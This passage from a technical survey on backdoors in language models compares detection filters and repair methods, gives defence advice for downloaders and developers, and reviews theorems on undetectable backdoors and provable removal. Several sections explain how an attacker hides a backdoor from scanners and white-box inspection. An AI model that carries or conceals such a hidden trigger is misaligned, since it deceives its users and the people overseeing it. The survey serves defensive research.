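With M = 10, the score is 11 if the average is 5 and 24 if the average is 1, so a single sharp peak scores higher than generally high values. Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of places in the network where this score varies least. The filter then rejects any prompt whose average score at those places is far above normal.

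The LoRAScan filter rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts (the attack rejection rate) and let through 96.6% of ordinary prompts (the benign pass rate). ONION, a filter that only checks the text for odd words, rejected 72.1% of triggered prompts and let through 94.4% of ordinary ones.

The researchers compared the filter with repairs by counting how often the bad behaviour appeared in the output. They counted a rejected prompt as no bad behaviour. The table averages their results over all the models and behaviours.

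| Defence | Bad behaviour with the trigger | Bad behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| LoRAScan | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CROW | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| Pruning | 78.2% | 8.9% |
| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) | 97.1% | 3.3% |

Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoors better than its average suggests. For the backdoors that switch off refusals, it lowered compliance with triggered harmful requests from 87% to 29%, but raised compliance without the trigger from 9% to 28%. The trigger then made almost no difference, and the remaining problem was that the models had lost many of their refusals. On Llama-3, compliance without the trigger rose from 3% to 52%. Clean data that included refusals might have prevented much of this loss.

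Models treated with CROW have almost the same results as untreated models, with and without the trigger. CROW's training may hardly have changed the models at the settings used here. That would fit the earlier evidence that CROW works mainly at a high learning rate, and it makes this a weak test of the method at its best.

The comparison also favours filters because they can refuse a triggered question, whereas a perfect repair would answer it normally. Refusing hardly matters if only the attacker uses the trigger. But if the trigger is an ordinary word such as "Thanksgiving", people with innocent questions about the holiday get no answer. LoRAScan also rejected 34 of every 1,000 ordinary prompts, though its threshold would have rejected only about one if the scores had followed a bell curve.

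The filter takes about 12 seconds to set up and 30 milliseconds per prompt. It works only while the adapter is separate from the base model, and anyone who uses the adapter without the filter is still exposed to the backdoor. Obidov and Guo mention that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out the spikes, but they didn't test this.

### Using detection to help removal

A recovered trigger makes removal much easier. The defender can use overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) and then check whether the backdoor stays suppressed.

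It's less clear what to do with a string that activates the backdoor but isn't the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models also responded to words that nobody had planted, so overwriting one string may leave others active. Training on substitutes for the real trigger has had mixed results. SANDE's artificial vectors worked well, but the approximate triggers from the 2024 competition mostly helped little without LAT.

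A defender might instead try to delete the signal the detector found. This often fails, because a part of the network can carry information about the trigger without causing the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features in the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the model from switching language. Features in the residual stream were better targets. Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering against their probe's direction lowered the ASR by 44% at most, and steering worked no better in *Ghost Hunt* with Anthropic's questions.

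For the same reason, scanning a repaired model is a poor test of the repair. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. A second scan of those weights would have shown no change, even though the backdoor still worked.

Removal without a trigger doesn't depend on detection, so a defender can apply it to every model. But in the example of 1,000 models, repairing all of them would put 990 clean models at risk to fix 10. Repairing only those the scanner flags would put 96 clean models at risk, but would miss about one of the 10 backdoors. The better policy depends on how much damage the repair does and how bad an undetected backdoor would be. Pirate training would never be worth applying to every model, but a repair that reduces a model's ability by less than 1% may be.

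### Choosing a defence for a downloaded model

Someone who has downloaded an open model can usually switch to a different copy, which is better than any repair. Zeng, Severi and colleagues advise users to prefer official releases with a traceable history and warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. If the suspect file is a fine-tuned version of a trusted model, the user can compare the two, or return to the original and repeat the fine-tuning on their own data.

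If the model has no good substitute, it makes sense to start with tests that leave it unchanged. A scan for triggers is a good first test because the user can check any candidate trigger by hand and then train against it. If the suspect part is a LoRA adapter, the user can keep it separate and filter the prompts. Training without a known trigger makes more sense when the user has other reasons for suspicion, or plans to fine-tune the model anyway and can test it for lost abilities.

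None of these steps justifies giving the model unlimited access. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping passwords, sensitive files and important systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and logging its commands and network connections. These precautions reduce the harm from any backdoor, including one that the scanner missed or the repair only suppressed. They are especially important because cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

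### Choosing a defence when training a model

A developer who controls training has much better options, because they have the data and earlier checkpoints. If a scan recovers a trigger, the developer can search the training data for it, delete the poisoned examples and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the model saw them. If the search finds all the poison, the developer doesn't need to know whether fine-tuning erases a backdoor or only suppresses it. Retraining becomes expensive if the poison entered early in pretraining, and overwriting the trigger may then be the only affordable choice.

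The developer can also make a backdoor harder to learn. While fine-tuning models on poisoned data, Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the features that several backdoors share. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR of a backdoor for harmful requests was 3% with this method and 95% without it. On the smaller Gemma model, the method hardly changed the ASR of a backdoor that depended on the user's country, which was 29% with it and 32% without. The method doesn't require the trigger, but it does require known backdoors to learn the shared features from.

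Clean training data doesn't protect a developer from an employee who edits the finished weights. The developer can guard against this by comparing the model with the last checkpoint from training, both before deployment and after every update. Checking that the weights are the ones training produced is far easier than judging whether they look unusual, which is what an outside user has to do.

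## Can it be proved that a backdoor is gone?

A defender can provably neutralise any backdoor, even an undetectable one, in a few kinds of model, but language models are not among them. None of the training methods described so far has been proved to remove arbitrary backdoors from a language model. Testing can only bound how often a model fails on the kinds of prompt tested, whereas a proof would have to cover every input, including those that only the attacker can write.

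### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly sells a service that tells applicants how to change minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the model approves them. Anyone who holds a secret key can trigger the backdoor by slightly changing any input, so it has no fixed trigger phrase.

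A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A black-box observer can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A white-box observer also has the weights.

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid one. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. Ordinary inputs almost never contain one, so the model is as accurate as before. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a red team trying a trillion strings a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try that many. Hubinger's example of a trigger made of the factors of RSA-2048 is also easy to check but hard to produce.

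The theorem from Goldwasser and colleagues covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Even someone with the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. They might still notice that the network contains a signature check, because the researchers did not try to disguise it.

Another theorem in the same paper matters more for removal by training. It shows that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the training data. The rewritten network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Suppose a network used the median of three copies of a weight, all equal to 2. Raising one copy to 2.1 leaves the median at 2, so the gradient for each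 copy is zero. Even training on the real trigger with correct answers wouldn't change such a network. However, a defender would notice that the model wasn't learning. The theorem also doesn't cover other repairs, such as adding noise to the weights or replacing some of them.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. One kind of network computes

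h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ),

where training sets only the weights w. The attacker trains honestly on the client's data but tampers with the random vectors g, in a way that looks like ordinary randomness to anyone without the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of the cosines, so a total of 0.7 becomes about −0.7 and the label changes. Detecting the tampering would be as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar theorem for networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, assumes that another well-studied problem, planted clique, is hard.

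These backdoors are easier to steal than the signature version. The key is the same for every input, so someone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and use the backdoor too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the backdoor provides.

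Later theorems apply to larger models, but under other restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) assumes that the honest model has also gone through indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the technique far from practical.

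One theorem covers deep networks with a frozen random first layer that compresses n input numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker gets a secret vector that they can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. Even with unlimited computing power, an observer can tell such a model from one without a planted backdoor with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), leaving out logarithmic factors. With n = 100m, that limit is about 0.1. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because they learn their first layer.

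Draguns and colleagues (2024) proposed "unelicitable" transformer backdoors, which a defender can't trigger even with full access to the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains that Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic functions directly into the transformer's weights. Red-teaming can't expose such a backdoor, so a defender can't find the trigger and overwrite it.

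### Backdoors that a model learns from data

In all these constructions the attacker writes the weights or chooses the random numbers. Kaneko proved that an attacker who only poisons the labels of training data can't get the same protection. Poisoned training uses examples of triggered and ordinary inputs to teach the model to apply the trigger rule to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, neither the defender nor the poisoned model can learn it, so the attack fails too.

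Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data, where guessing gives 50%.

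| Rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new lists.

The proof helps only a defender who already has representative examples of the trigger, and getting those examples is the main difficulty with an unknown backdoor. In another experiment, the backdoor required several strings to appear together, and the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers. This worked for up to eight strings, though it usually took more examples than the attacker had needed, and it mostly failed for ten. The theorem is about learning the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor, but a defender who has the rule can generate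 triggers for overwrite fine-tuning.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The received model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a small random sample. The true relationship between inputs and answers must also have a known structure, such as being close to linear. The attacker controls the model but not this relationship. In these theorems, the inputs must also be spread evenly over a known region. The defender does not need access to the model's weights.

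Under these conditions, the defender gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. Some answers may still be wrong, but the attacker can't choose which ones.

The simplest case is a function that is close to linear. Suppose the answer at a suspect input x* should be 5, but a backdoor makes the model f return 50. The defender never asks the model about x*. They pick a random input x and a second input x′ on the line from x* through x, at distances r and r′ from x*. A linear function changes at a constant rate along this line, so the defender can work back to its value at x*:

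estimate = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′), where λ = r / (r − r′).

Here are three invented pairs:

| r and r′ | True values | Model's answers | λ | Estimate at x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 6.6 and 6.2 | 6.61 and 6.19 | 4 | 4.93 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 4.1 and 4.5 | 4.10 and 4.51 | 2.25 | 5.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 5.6 and 5.9 | 5.60 and 9.90 | −2 | −3.00 |

The last pair happened to include another input the attacker corrupted, but the median of the three estimates is still 4.93, close to the true value of 5.

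The method chooses distances so that x and x′ are each distributed like ordinary random inputs. A model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong on only a few such inputs, so most pairs give good estimates. Averaging the model's answers near x* would be less safe, because the attacker could corrupt all of them.

The main drawback is that small errors grow. In the first row, two errors of 0.01 become an error of 0.07. The growth is worse with more input numbers, because most of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, which makes r and r′ almost equal and λ large. For n input numbers, if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, the theorem guarantees an estimate within δ of the clean answer, except with negligible probability. With n = 100 and δ = 1, this condition requires the model to be accurate to within 0.0005 on those inputs. The attacker can still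 influence where the estimate falls within the margin δ. For polynomials of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, or roughly 700 million for degree 3 and 100 inputs.

This procedure leaves the backdoor in place and changes only how the defender uses the model. For another class of functions, the defender can build a new model. The inputs are strings of yes-or-no values, and the true function is a weighted sum of simple patterns, none of which has a very small weight. Shallow decision trees are an example. An accurate model can't leave out one of these patterns or include a false one of similar weight, because either error would lower its accuracy too much. The defender uses the suspect model to identify the important patterns, measures their weights again on clean data and builds the new model from them.

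Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that if the true function has no structure, a defender who can only query the model can do no better than to train a new model from scratch.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies, as a game, whether a defender can recognise a trigger when the model receives it. The attacker picks a function and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which it got. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can almost always win when ε is small enough.

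Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable. General-purpose circuits are not, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Defending decision trees takes especially little computation. A tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random input has probability 2⁻ᵈ of reaching a given endpoint that is d questions deep. An attacker who can change very few inputs needs an endpoint that few inputs reach, so the defender flags any input that takes unusually many questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million takes 30 questions or more, so false alarms are rare.

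This defence examines how the model reached its answer, and Christiano and colleagues think similar defences might work against deceptive alignment. Their theorems don't cover that case because they assume a randomly chosen trigger. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, but a trained network could still be hard to understand in a looser sense. A developer who also has the training data and history may be able to find the trigger anyway.

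### What follows for language models

The negative theorems rule out a scanner that could certify any model from an untrusted source. They don't show that backdoors learned from poisoned data are undetectable, and practical detectors have found many that researchers planted. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected in 2022 that data poisoning would usually leave detectable traces. The theorems matter most to someone who downloads a model, because its supplier may have controlled the weights or the random numbers used in training.

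The positive theorems don't carry over to language models either, because nobody knows of a suitable structure in open-ended text. A linear function's value at one point can be calculated from its values at two others on the same line, but the right response to a request for secure code can't be worked out from the responses to random other prompts, and many different responses could be right. Narrower tasks may have more structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues list finding such structure in real-world data as an open problem.

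Some repairs for language models have exact mathematical properties, but these don't guarantee that a backdoor is gone. NEEDLE blocks only the direction it measured, and only in the layers it edits. Latent adversarial training trains only against the changes its search finds.

It may be easier to prove how a model was trained than to prove that it has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would let a training company prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, with random numbers it couldn't manipulate. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't help if the agreed data were already poisoned, because honest training would then produce the backdoor.
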